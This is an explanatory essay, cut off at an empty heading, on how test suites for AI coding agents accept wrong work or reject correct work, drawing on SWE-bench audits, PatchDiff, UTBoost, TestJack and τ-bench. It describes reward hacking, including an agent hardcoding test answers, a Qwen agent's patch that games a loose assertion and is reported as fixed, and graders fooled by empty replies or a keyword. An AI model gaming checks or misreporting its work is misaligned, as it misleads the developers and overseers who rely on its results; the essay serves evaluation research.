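# Proxy tests for AI agents: the gap between passing checks and solving the task

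## What it means for an agent to pass a test

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools. For instance, a coding agent searches the files of a software project, edits some of them, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again until it submits its work. The model uses its tools through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the scaffold affects an agent's score about as much as the model does.

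Usually a program decides whether an agent's work counts as a success, and the set of automatic checks it runs is called a test suite. A benchmark is a published collection of tasks, each with its own suite, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 210 new code benchmarks in 2024 and 316 in 2025 in *TESTJACK*. They write that nearly all code benchmarks treat a task as solved once the submission passes a suite that the benchmark's makers fixed before publication.

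A suite of this kind is a proxy test, a check that people use in place of judging directly whether the agent solved the task, because it is cheaper or faster. Companies report pass rates as evidence of progress and train models on passes and failures, so it matters a good deal whether an agent that passes has solved the task.

### A small example

Suppose a company runs an app with which friends share restaurant bills, and the app pays an outside web service to do the arithmetic. The company gives an agent these instructions, which make up the task statement:

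> Write a function split_bill(total, people) to replace the web service we pay for. It divides a total in cents among a number of people as evenly as possible, and returns a list of whole-cent shares that add up to the total.

A programmer at the company writes four tests.

```
split_bill(900, 3)  == [300, 300, 300]
split_bill(1000, 4) == [250, 250, 250, 250]
split_bill(500, 1)  == [500]
split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
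```

Each line runs the function on one input and compares the output with an expected value. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) treats these as separate jobs, which is useful because either can go wrong without the other. A test oracle is the source of a test's expected result. Here the oracle is the programmer, who worked out the shares by hand and typed them in.

If the suite had only the first three tests, an agent could pass it with a function that divides the total by the number of people, drops the remainder and charges everyone the result. On a ten-dollar bill for three people, this function charges each person 333 cents, leaving one cent unpaid. Work that passes the test suite but does not do what the task statement asks is a false pass.

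The fourth test prevents a false pass by catching the missing cent, but it also introduces a false failure, in which work that does what the task statement asks fails the suite. The statement doesn't specify who pays the odd cent, so a function that returns [333, 333, 334] does everything the company asked for and still fails.

A better oracle exists for this task. The programmer could drop the expected lists and check that there are as many shares as people, that the shares add up to the total, and that no two differ by more than a cent. An answer is correct if and only if it has all three properties. Running this check on every bill up to $10,000 and every party of up to a hundred people would take a hundred million calls, or an afternoon of computing at most. A function that passed would be behaviourally correct over that range, meaning that it does what the task statement says on every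 input, including those an ordinary suite would never try. Few real tasks have such a short statement or so few inputs.

### How SWE-bench grades an agent

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for benchmarks of coding agents. It is built from material on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug or ask for a feature in a short text called an issue. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful developers include tests in the pull request so that the bug cannot come back unnoticed. A resolved issue therefore comes with most of what a benchmark needs: a description of the problem, tests, and a human-written solution that the maintainers accepted. That solution serves as the reference solution, often called the gold patch.

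Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests twice, first on the old code and then with the rest of the pull request applied. They kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and there were no installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

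The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the code has 438,000 lines, and the reference solution changes about 33 of them. The agent does not see the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, and cannot run them while it works. Such tests are called held-out tests. The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The grading program applies the patch to the old code and runs two sets of tests.

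Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution, so passing them is evidence that the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the reference solution and check that existing behaviour still works. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test determines whether the issue counts as resolved, though one test can make several comparisons. The regression tests also don't cover the whole project. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 of the tasks, runs only the tests in files that the original developer's test changes touched.

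Under the grading rule described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test in both sets passes, and as unresolved otherwise. A partial fix therefore scores the same as a fix that breaks something else, or as no valid patch.

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI. In the same article, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, partly because an audit had found tests that reject correct work. Newer benchmarks use the same grading scheme with different tasks. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover other programming languages, issues that include images,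 and longer jobs.

### Why use a proxy at all

Some benchmarks have a competent person read the work instead. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in a field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole, an approach that OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. This is harder when there are many attempts to grade. OpenAI used 64 independent runs to find out which tasks in SWE-bench Verified its o3 model could not solve consistently. If each run covered all 500 tasks, human graders would have to read 32,000 patches for one model.

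Using another AI model to read the attempts lowers the cost, but not to a negligible amount. Yao and colleagues had an AI agent examine attempts that had already passed and write new tests for each. Their figures imply a cost of roughly $26,000 for the 2,931 passing attempts on three benchmarks, or about nine dollars each. By comparison, running an existing test on one more attempt requires only a single execution.

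Tasks with tests have also become cheap to make. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a pipeline in which AI agents set up the software environment and tests for a GitHub issue. With a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the pipeline turned 269 of 671 issues into valid tasks, at an average of 4.5 cents each.

Repeatability matters as much as price. The official SWE-bench service runs every patch against a frozen copy of the project inside a container, a sealed software environment, so the same patch should get the same result next month or in another laboratory. Human reviewers are less consistent because they tire, disagree and change jobs. In SWE-Factory's trials, the automatic reading of whether the tests had passed agreed with manual inspection in every case. This doesn't show that the code was right, but it does mean that rival companies can agree on a score even when they disagree about what it means.

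Finally, tests can be used to train an agent as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The grader has to score every attempt quickly and at any hour, so a panel of engineers can't do the job. Training by imitation doesn't need this check, because the model copies answers it is given instead of finding its own. When Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 human fixes to train a model of their own, they did not require the fixes to come with tests.

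Jimenez and colleagues justify the choice of code by arguing that a good benchmark task is hard to solve and easy to verify. This seems right but incomplete. Without automatic tests, nobody would have measured agents on anything like the present scale. But for half a century before anyone tested an agent, software engineers had been asking how easy code is to verify.

### Bugs, oracles and the right product

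The best-known remark on the subject is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's statement in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He reached this conclusion by considering a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for.

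Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, gives an exception for programs with a finite set of inputs, where you can try them all. The bill-splitting function was an example. But Dijkstra's circuit also has a finite set of inputs, and a processor that does a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months to try all 2<sup>54</sup>. Circuits now multiply 64-bit numbers, which gives 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, too many to try. A project of 438,000 lines doesn't even have a list of inputs to start from.

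Dijkstra wanted programmers to stop treating programs as black boxes and to structure their code so that they could reason about why it works. He thought they could not convincingly demonstrate its correctness otherwise. The SWE-bench grader, by contrast, runs the patched code and checks only the results, so a patch that nobody could understand scores as well as a clear one if both pass the same tests.

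His argument concerns untested inputs. Testing any input also requires an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the output is correct, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if using one is too difficult in practice. A program that people write to find an unknown answer is a natural example, since anyone who had the answer would not need the program.

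*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the problem, describes oracles that come from a formal specification, from an existing reference such as an earlier version of the program, or from the assumption that a program should not crash. When none of these will do, a person has to judge the output. SWE-bench's regression tests rely on the earlier version, because whatever worked before the fix should still work. Its fail-to-pass tests rely on the judgement of the developer who fixed the issue, which was written down once and is applied to every agent. That developer had one particular fix in mind and was not considering how others might solve the same problem.

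Barr and colleagues also supply exact terms for the two ways in which an oracle can go wrong. They imagine an ideal oracle, the ground truth *G*, that always gives the right answer, and compare a real oracle *D* with it. Let *a* be one observed run of the program, its inputs together with its responses. Then *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right:

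- soundness: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)
- completeness: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

They write that an oracle generally cannot be both sound and complete. The fourth bill-splitting test is sound because [334, 333, 333] is a correct answer, but incomplete because other answers are also correct.

These definitions apply to single runs, whereas a benchmark result covers a whole piece of work. Each of the first three bill-splitting tests is sound, but the function that loses a cent still passes them all because none of them uses a bill that leaves a remainder. Better oracles alone therefore cannot rule out false passes; the tests also need the right inputs.

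The discussion so far has taken the task statement for granted. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), the software engineer Barry Boehm separated verification from validation. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* puts his distinction as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. A test suite derived from a task statement can help only with verification.

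Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes a team that programmed an order-processing system very well, using the approved top-down method, but had not spent enough effort deciding what the system should do. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced. Careful testing against the specification would not have helped, because the specification itself was wrong. A vague specification is no better, because "there is nothing to test against", as Boehm (1983) writes in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*. He advised replacing phrases such as "real-time response" with a number of seconds. This is sound advice, but it carries a risk that matters for agents, because the number may be wrong even though it is easier to test than the phrase.

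### From "passed" to "solved"

With these ideas in hand, one can write out the inference from a pass to a solved task. It needs four premises.

1. *The tests accept only work that does what the task statement says.* The function that loses a cent shows how this fails. It is wrong on inputs that the first three tests leave out.

2. *The tests stay as reliable when the agent works towards them.* A programmer who has never seen the tests will make ordinary mistakes, and a suite may catch most of those. An agent that can read the four bill-splitting tests could write a function that recognises those four bills and returns the four expected lists. That would be reward hacking: scoring well by a route that the task's author did not intend and would not accept. Hiding the tests blocks this particular trick, but a model that has trained on thousands of similar suites may still have learned what suites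 tend to check.

3. *What the tests check is the thing requested.* Suppose the agent's split_bill quietly sends each bill to the same paid web service and passes on the reply. Its answers are right on every input, so even the hundred million calls would find nothing amiss. But the company asked for a replacement for the service, and it does not have one.

4. *The task statement captures the need.* The need is the change in the world that the person setting the task wants, or what software engineers call the requirement. Perhaps the app's users complain about sharing bills because the one who had soup pays for someone else's steak. An even split, correct to the cent and computed on the phone, leaves them as annoyed as before. The mistake is one of problem framing, the choice of what problem to solve, and the company made it before the agent began.

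If anyone had tests that accepted only work that does everything the statement says, the second and third premises would be unnecessary. No agent could get wrong work through, however hard it tried, and the disguised web service would fail too. In practice, people judge a suite by trying it on a sample of work, usually from humans or earlier agents, and looking at the outputs. They learn only that the suite rejects the wrong outputs in that sample. The second premise extends this finding to agents that aim at passing the suite, and the third extends it from outputs to the product. Each can be false even when the evidence for the first looks good, so they should be examined separately.

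The fourth premise is of another kind. No improvement to the tests can secure it, since the tests take their standard from the statement.

People also infer from a failure that the task is not solved, as when they read a pass rate of 60% as meaning that the agent could not do the other 40%. This inference assumes that *the tests accept all work that meets the task statement*. That assumption is completeness applied to whole pieces of work, and the fourth bill-splitting test violates it by requiring the first person to pay the odd cent.

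Yao and colleagues put the relation between tests, statement and reference solution into a formula. Write *B*(*T*) for the behaviour that the tests check, *B*(*P*) for the behaviour that the task statement requires, and *B*(*G*) for the behaviour of the reference solution (*G* is now a program, no longer the ideal oracle). For a well-formed task they assume

*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*).

The tests check part of what the statement requires, and the reference solution does all of it, along with some incidental things that the statement leaves open. False passes are possible because *B*(*P*) contains behavior that *B*(*T*) does not. The first inclusion also implies the converse premise, because it means that the tests check nothing beyond what the statement requires. This assumption is generous for real benchmarks. Developers write tests with their own fix in mind, and incidental choices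 in that fix, such as who pays the odd cent, can easily end up in the tests.

Which premise matters most depends on how the score will be used. A company about to release an agent's code to customers is most at risk from false passes. A laboratory testing whether a model has reached some level of ability, perhaps a dangerous one, also has to worry about false failures, because they make the model look weaker than it is. Both are harmful in training, because a false pass rewards wrong work and a false failure teaches the model to avoid a correct solution.

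## Wrong work that passes

The first premise is that the tests accept only work that does what the task statement says. It fails if no test uses an input on which the work goes wrong. It also fails if a test uses such an input but its assertion, the line that compares the result with what the tester expects, is loose enough to accept a wrong result.

The function that loses a cent passed because no test used a bill that leaves a remainder. Suppose the programmer had added a test for splitting a ten-dollar bill among three people but, to avoid deciding who pays the odd cent, had checked only that the function returns three numbers. Even with this input, the function would charge each person 333 cents and pass.

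A test catches a bug only if it runs an input that triggers the bug and its assertion is strict enough to reject the result. Coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, so it doesn't measure how strict the assertions are. The test above runs every line of the function and so has full line coverage, despite its loose assertion.

### A flush that does nothing

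*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in which a loose assertion and a missing input let the same patch pass. The task comes from Django, a framework for building websites and one of the projects in SWE-bench. Programs often hold output in a buffer and send it in batches, which is faster. Calling flush sends whatever is waiting. Django's command-line tools print through a wrapper that passes text to an underlying output such as the terminal, but calling flush on the wrapper had no effect. A command could print "Working...", call flush and start a long job, and the user might see nothing until the job was over.

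The project's test for the fix replaces the flush of the underlying output with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. In outline, the test runs four lines:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

With the old code, lines 1 and 3 hand over text, and line 2 does nothing. Line 4 then fails because nothing has called the underlying flush. The reference solution gives the wrapper its own flush method, which calls the underlying flush if there is one. Line 2 now triggers that call, and line 4 passes.

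Gao gave the task to agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, under two conditions each. Both times, the Devstral agent wrote a repair like the reference solution. The Qwen agent left the wrapper's flush as it was and added a line to the end of the wrapper's write method:

```
self._out.flush()
```

With this patch, line 1 writes "Working..." and then flushes the underlying output, so the mock records a call. Line 2, the flush that the issue is about, still does nothing. Line 3 writes "OK" and flushes again. Line 4 passes because it checks only whether anything has called the mock. Gao recorded where the calls came from and found two from the writes and none from line 2. The patch also passed the other project tests that Gao had selected, and both times the agent reported the issue as fixed.

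The assertion was even looser than this. With the reference solution in place, Gao deleted line 2, so the test never called flush, and line 4 still passed. It probably passed because Python closes the wrapper once nothing is using it, and closing an output flushes it.

A stricter test is easy to write. It clears the mock's record just before line 2 and checks it immediately afterwards. Gao ran such a test, and Qwen's patch failed it while the reference solution and both of Devstral's repairs passed. The original test fails on the old code and passes on each repair, so no rule based only on those results can distinguish the good repairs from the bad ones.

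Qwen's patch flushes after every write, which does make "Working..." appear at once, as the person at the terminal wanted. Its other fault is that it calls flush without checking that the output object has that method. Some objects have a write method but no flush method, and writing to one of them now raises an error. Django accepted these objects before the patch and still accepts them with the reference solution, which checks for the method before calling it. The tests missed the error because none of them used such an object.

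This is one issue and one distinct patch, so it doesn't show how common false passes are, but it does show that a small flaw in a test can be enough to cause one. The test came from the project's own developers, it failed before the fix and passed after it, and a person reading it quickly would probably say that it tests flushing.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers had met this problem years earlier in automated program repair, where a program searches for a change to faulty code that makes its tests pass. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch "plausible" if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and "correct" only if the patch removed the defect.

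GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs. For 37 of those 55, Qi and colleagues found that none of the patches was plausible. Some of the test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it finished with exit code 0, which by convention means it ended without an error. Qi and colleagues called such checks weak proxies. When they checked the plausible patches for correctness, they found that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

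Most of the plausible patches removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, or to a command that makes the program stop or return early. If a feature misbehaves in one test and no other test needs it, deleting the feature is enough to pass the tests. Some of these deletions opened security holes. Qi and colleagues also built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3.

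They also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced no patches. The better tests eliminated the false passes but did not enable GenProg to find correct repairs.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) found that a second test suite, hidden from the repair system, helps to detect plausible but wrong patches, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) report in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. SWE-bench already keeps its tests hidden, so Wang and colleagues warn that findings about older repair systems, which had access to the tests while searching for a patch, may not carry over to it.

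HumanEval, an early and popular benchmark for language models, has 164 tasks, each to write one short function, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly, but its last line turned the result into a set, a Python structure that keeps no order. With the small numbers in HumanEval's tests, the set happened to come out sorted, so the function passed. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

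Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, automated the search for inputs that expose wrong code. They showed ChatGPT each task's reference solution and some existing inputs, and asked for difficult new ones. A program then made thousands of small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded any results that the task did not allow. A function failed if its output differed from the reference solution's. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task.

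The largest drop in pass rates across 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per task the measure allowed. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval scored above it on HumanEval+. HumanEval's main weakness was which inputs its tests left out, more than how few tests it had. Liu and colleagues also selected a much smaller suite, keeping tests that reach different branches of the code, catch bugs planted in the reference solution, or catch other models' mistakes. This suite averages 16 tests per task and was about as effective as the full one.

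### How researchers found false passes on SWE-bench

SWE-bench tasks are much harder to test this way, because a patch may change several files in a large project and there is no single function to feed with inputs. But the benchmark has a reference solution for every task, and Wang and colleagues used these solutions to examine 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from three systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

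The first check was to run the projects' existing tests. Because the official grader runs only some of a project's test files, a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. In one Django task, CodeStory's patch changed how the software encodes session data in an older format. The result no longer worked with the existing function for decoding that format, and a test in another file failed. Running all of the projects' test files exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%, and lowered the three systems' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Adding these tests would be one of the easiest ways to improve the benchmark, since the developers had already written them.

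Wang and colleagues then looked for patches that pass every existing test but are still wrong. Their tool, PatchDiff, runs two versions of a program in the same way and looks for differences in behaviour, a method called differential testing. It first finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to code changed by the agent's patch or the reference solution. It then gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

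One example comes from SymPy, an algebra library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic simplification off, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The reference solution fixes the faulty check, while CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off. The patch removes the error described in the issue and passes the tests, but it makes SymPy accept imaginary coordinates when simplification is off. PatchDiff's test exposes this fault by trying to create such a point.

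PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. Some of these patches could still be right, because two good solutions can differ in ways that don't matter, so Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in which the patches differed.

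Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made unnecessary changes that did harm, and two contained plain mistakes, such as a reference to an error type that the code never defined. That reference would crash the program whenever the line ran, but no test ran it. Among all 77, the difference came from something extra in the agent's patch 21 times and from something missing only 4 times. Existing tests are not well suited to catching additions, because the developers who wrote them could not know what an agent would add.

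Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They extrapolated from the sample and added the wrong patches that only the existing tests had caught. The estimate counts all the undecided patches as right, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. The true figure is presumably nearer 11%, but better tests would not narrow the range, because it comes from the vagueness of the issues. In one undecided case, saving a Matplotlib chart to a file crashed, and the only fix requested in the issue was to stop the crash. The agent's patch does that but leaves the reloaded chart without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the reference solution keeps the canvas available.

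*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write more tests for each issue, narrowing from the likely files to the functions and lines where new tests belong. It then runs the tests on the reference solution and on every agent's passing patch. When a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers review the case. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

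One example comes from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Resolving the issue requires making a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The project's test deletes whole rows, so the x and y values are missing together. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing x and y values separately and raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The lengths never differ in the project's test, so the patch passes. It fails a new test that leaves out a single x value.

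Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed new tests. Among the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, they found 23 with insufficient tests, and 170 of the 599 passing patches for those tasks failed.

They also found a fault in how the grader reads test results. The grader gets the results from a log of the test run, and the program that read the log often recorded a line of description as the name of a test. A real test could then fail without the grader counting it. Correcting this exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Altogether, 345 patches across the two benchmarks changed from passing to failing.

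On SWE-bench Verified, the correction removed 169 passes from 45 agents, lowering their scores by less than one percentage point on average. But the scores were so close that 11 agents changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55%, followed by devlo with 54.2%, and after the correction they tied for first place with 53.6%.

Wang and colleagues' estimate of the inflation is several times larger than this. The two studies covered different agents, which may explain some of the gap. The difference in methods matters more, because the number of false passes a study reports depends a good deal on how thoroughly the patches are checked. Yu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it failed one of their tests or the corrected log showed a failure. Wang and colleagues used a new set of tests targeted at each patch, then used a sample to estimate what they had not checked by hand.

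### Final states and matching text

Many agents produce no code to test. An agent that handles airline bookings changes a database, and an agent that looks something up returns a sentence. Benchmarks for such work usually compare the final database with an expected state, or search the agent's reply for expected words. These checks are assertions too, and they can be as loose as the one in the flush test.

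*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of such faults, called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applies it to ten well-known benchmarks. The most striking result concerns τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and a good agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse. The grader counts such a task as a success if the database is unchanged at the end.

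An agent that returns empty responses passes every impossible task, because the check only requires the database to be unchanged. In the version that Zhu and colleagues examined, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks were impossible, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% and 6%. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some of the impossible ones. It presumably completed some of the possible tasks, yet it scored lower than the agent that did nothing.

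It is reasonable to require an unchanged database after a refusal, but that result, like a flushed output, can come from more than one sequence of events. To tell a refusal from silence, the grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

An agent that submits nothing scores zero on SWE-bench because every task has at least one test that fails on the old code. Benchmarks that compare states don't guarantee this unless their makers check for it, which takes one run of an agent that does nothing.

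Text matching can also pass wrong answers. A search for "42" succeeds on the reply "it is not 42" and on a reply that lists every number up to a hundred. In a few τ-bench tasks, the expected answer was text from the database and could appear anywhere in the reply, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and the language model used as a judge accepted an empty reply for some tasks with no answer. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 1.4% to 5.2%.

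Some checks look for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one type of attack, the intruder uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause if a certain condition is true, and learns from the delay whether it is. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could get credit for an attack by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

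In all, seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in what Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity, so a positive result did not reliably indicate success. Missing inputs contributed as much to these flaws as loose assertions did. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips and compares their output with a reference on random numbers. It varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which inflated the share of programs it counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. Random numbers can also be a poor choice of input. Relu, a common operation in machine learning, replaces every negative number with zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that used only negative inputs.

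### Strengthening the tests

People found these false passes by writing better tests, and benchmark makers could do the same. Language models have made such tests easier to write, and two projects from 2026 show how much this approach can achieve.

Yao and colleagues used a system called TestJack, in which an agent audits attempts that have already passed the official tests. For each attempt, the agent splits the task statement into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests don't check. It looks for requirements that the attempt may violate and writes a test for each. Yao and colleagues count an attempt as refuted only if at least one new test checks something the statement requires, and the reference solution passes that test but the attempt fails it. A second agent decides whether the test checks something the statement requires, and it may not use the reference solution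 to work out what those requirements are.

The conditions guard against opposite mistakes. A model that writes tests from the statement alone may give them wrong expected answers, and running the tests on the reference solution exposes this. Tests based on the reference solution alone, like PatchDiff's, may reject an attempt because it differs in a detail the statement leaves open. Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided patches differed from the reference solution in such details.

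Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
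| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied almost two-thirds of the attempts. Without it, the figure would be 18.6%. DeepSWE did far worse than SWE-bench Verified, even though its tasks and tests were written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. A likely reason is that its tasks are longer. When a task has more requirements, an agent has more chances to miss one, and the test writer has more chances to leave one out.

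Both causes of false passes appear among the DeepSWE attempts. One task concerns assigning values to selected positions in a list, including in reverse order. One agent's code overwrites values it still has to read when a program copies a list's values into the same list in reverse order. The official tests missed this bug because they always took the new values from a separate list. In another task, the official test only compared the lengths of two pieces of compressed data. One agent's patch cut the first piece short whenever it wasn't already smaller than the second, which passed the test but made the compressed data invalid.

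Such tests catch far fewer wrong attempts when they are written before any agent tries the task. Yao and colleagues used an earlier method called SWE-ABS, which strengthens each test suite in advance, on three of the benchmarks. It caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. TestJack's own analysis of the tasks, done without looking at any attempt, caught 13.4%. Many of the mistakes depend on how a particular agent went about the work, so they are hard to foresee from the task statement.

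A compromise is to audit a few attempts per task and run the resulting tests on all the others. This recovered 72.4% of the refutations for about 15% of the cost. But the full audit had refuted only about half of the attempts that these tests rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task statements. On DeepSWE, the cheaper method would reject 64% of the passing attempts instead of 43.5%, and some of the extra rejections are probably unfair. Additional tests are useful only if they check things that the task statement requires.

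Programming contests avoid most of this vagueness, because their problems specify exactly which inputs are possible and what the output should be. Their official tests are also written by experts who expect contestants to make mistakes. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for false passes on AtCoder, a contest site. They took 20,375 human submissions to 106 problems, all of which the official tests had accepted. For each problem, they gave an agent the statement and one human solution, and asked it for up to 50 difficult inputs. The agent did not see the official tests or any of the audited programs, except when the solution it was given was one of them.

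Xie and colleagues determined the right output by running eight accepted solutions and taking the answer those solutions agreed on. They also checked that every input followed the problem's rules, since a program isn't wrong for failing on an input that the problem statement excludes. OpenAI's Codex agent at first seemed to have exposed 729 wrong programs, but in 125 of those cases, almost all from one problem, a vote among more solutions showed that the expected answer was wrong. Another 15 were only rounding differences.

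That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited. Xie and colleagues repeated the audit with four more agents, and the five together found 906, or 4.4%. So even careful test suites for precisely stated problems had accepted wrong programs. The rate is well below those for software projects, but the comparison is rough because people wrote the contest programs.

The agents' tests also missed errors that the official ones caught. When Xie and colleagues ran them on programs that AtCoder had rejected, 1,136 of those programs passed Codex's tests. Replacing the official tests with the agent's would have exchanged one set of false passes for another, so it makes sense to run both.

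The same results show why surviving an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. A single wrong answer on a permitted input proves that a program is wrong, while surviving shows only that it was right on the inputs somebody tried. The most successful of the five agents found 597 of the 906 wrong programs. The other 309 survived every test it tried, so they would have looked correct to anyone relying on that agent's audit alone.

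A patch that survives an audit is more likely to be correct, and how much more likely depends on how often the audit catches wrong patches. Suppose that 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong and that an audit catches two-thirds of the wrong ones, roughly the share that the best agent found on AtCoder. The audit would remove about 13 and leave 7 wrong patches among the remaining 87, so the share of false passes would fall from 20% to 8%. This calculation probably overstates the improvement, because the two-thirds is a share of only the wrong programs that at least one of the five agents exposed. Nobody knows how many wrong programs all five missed.

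## Correct work that fails

A failure shows that an agent couldn't do the task only if the tests accept every solution that meets the task statement. Benchmarks break this condition in two main ways. Overly strict tests enforce details that the statement never gave, such as the name of an internal function. Underspecified task statements leave out whole functions that the tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer. Either way, the agent fails for lack of information. The remedy for overly strict tests is to loosen them, because no user cares about those details. For underspecified statements, it is usually to add the missing request.

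### Two tasks with hidden requirements

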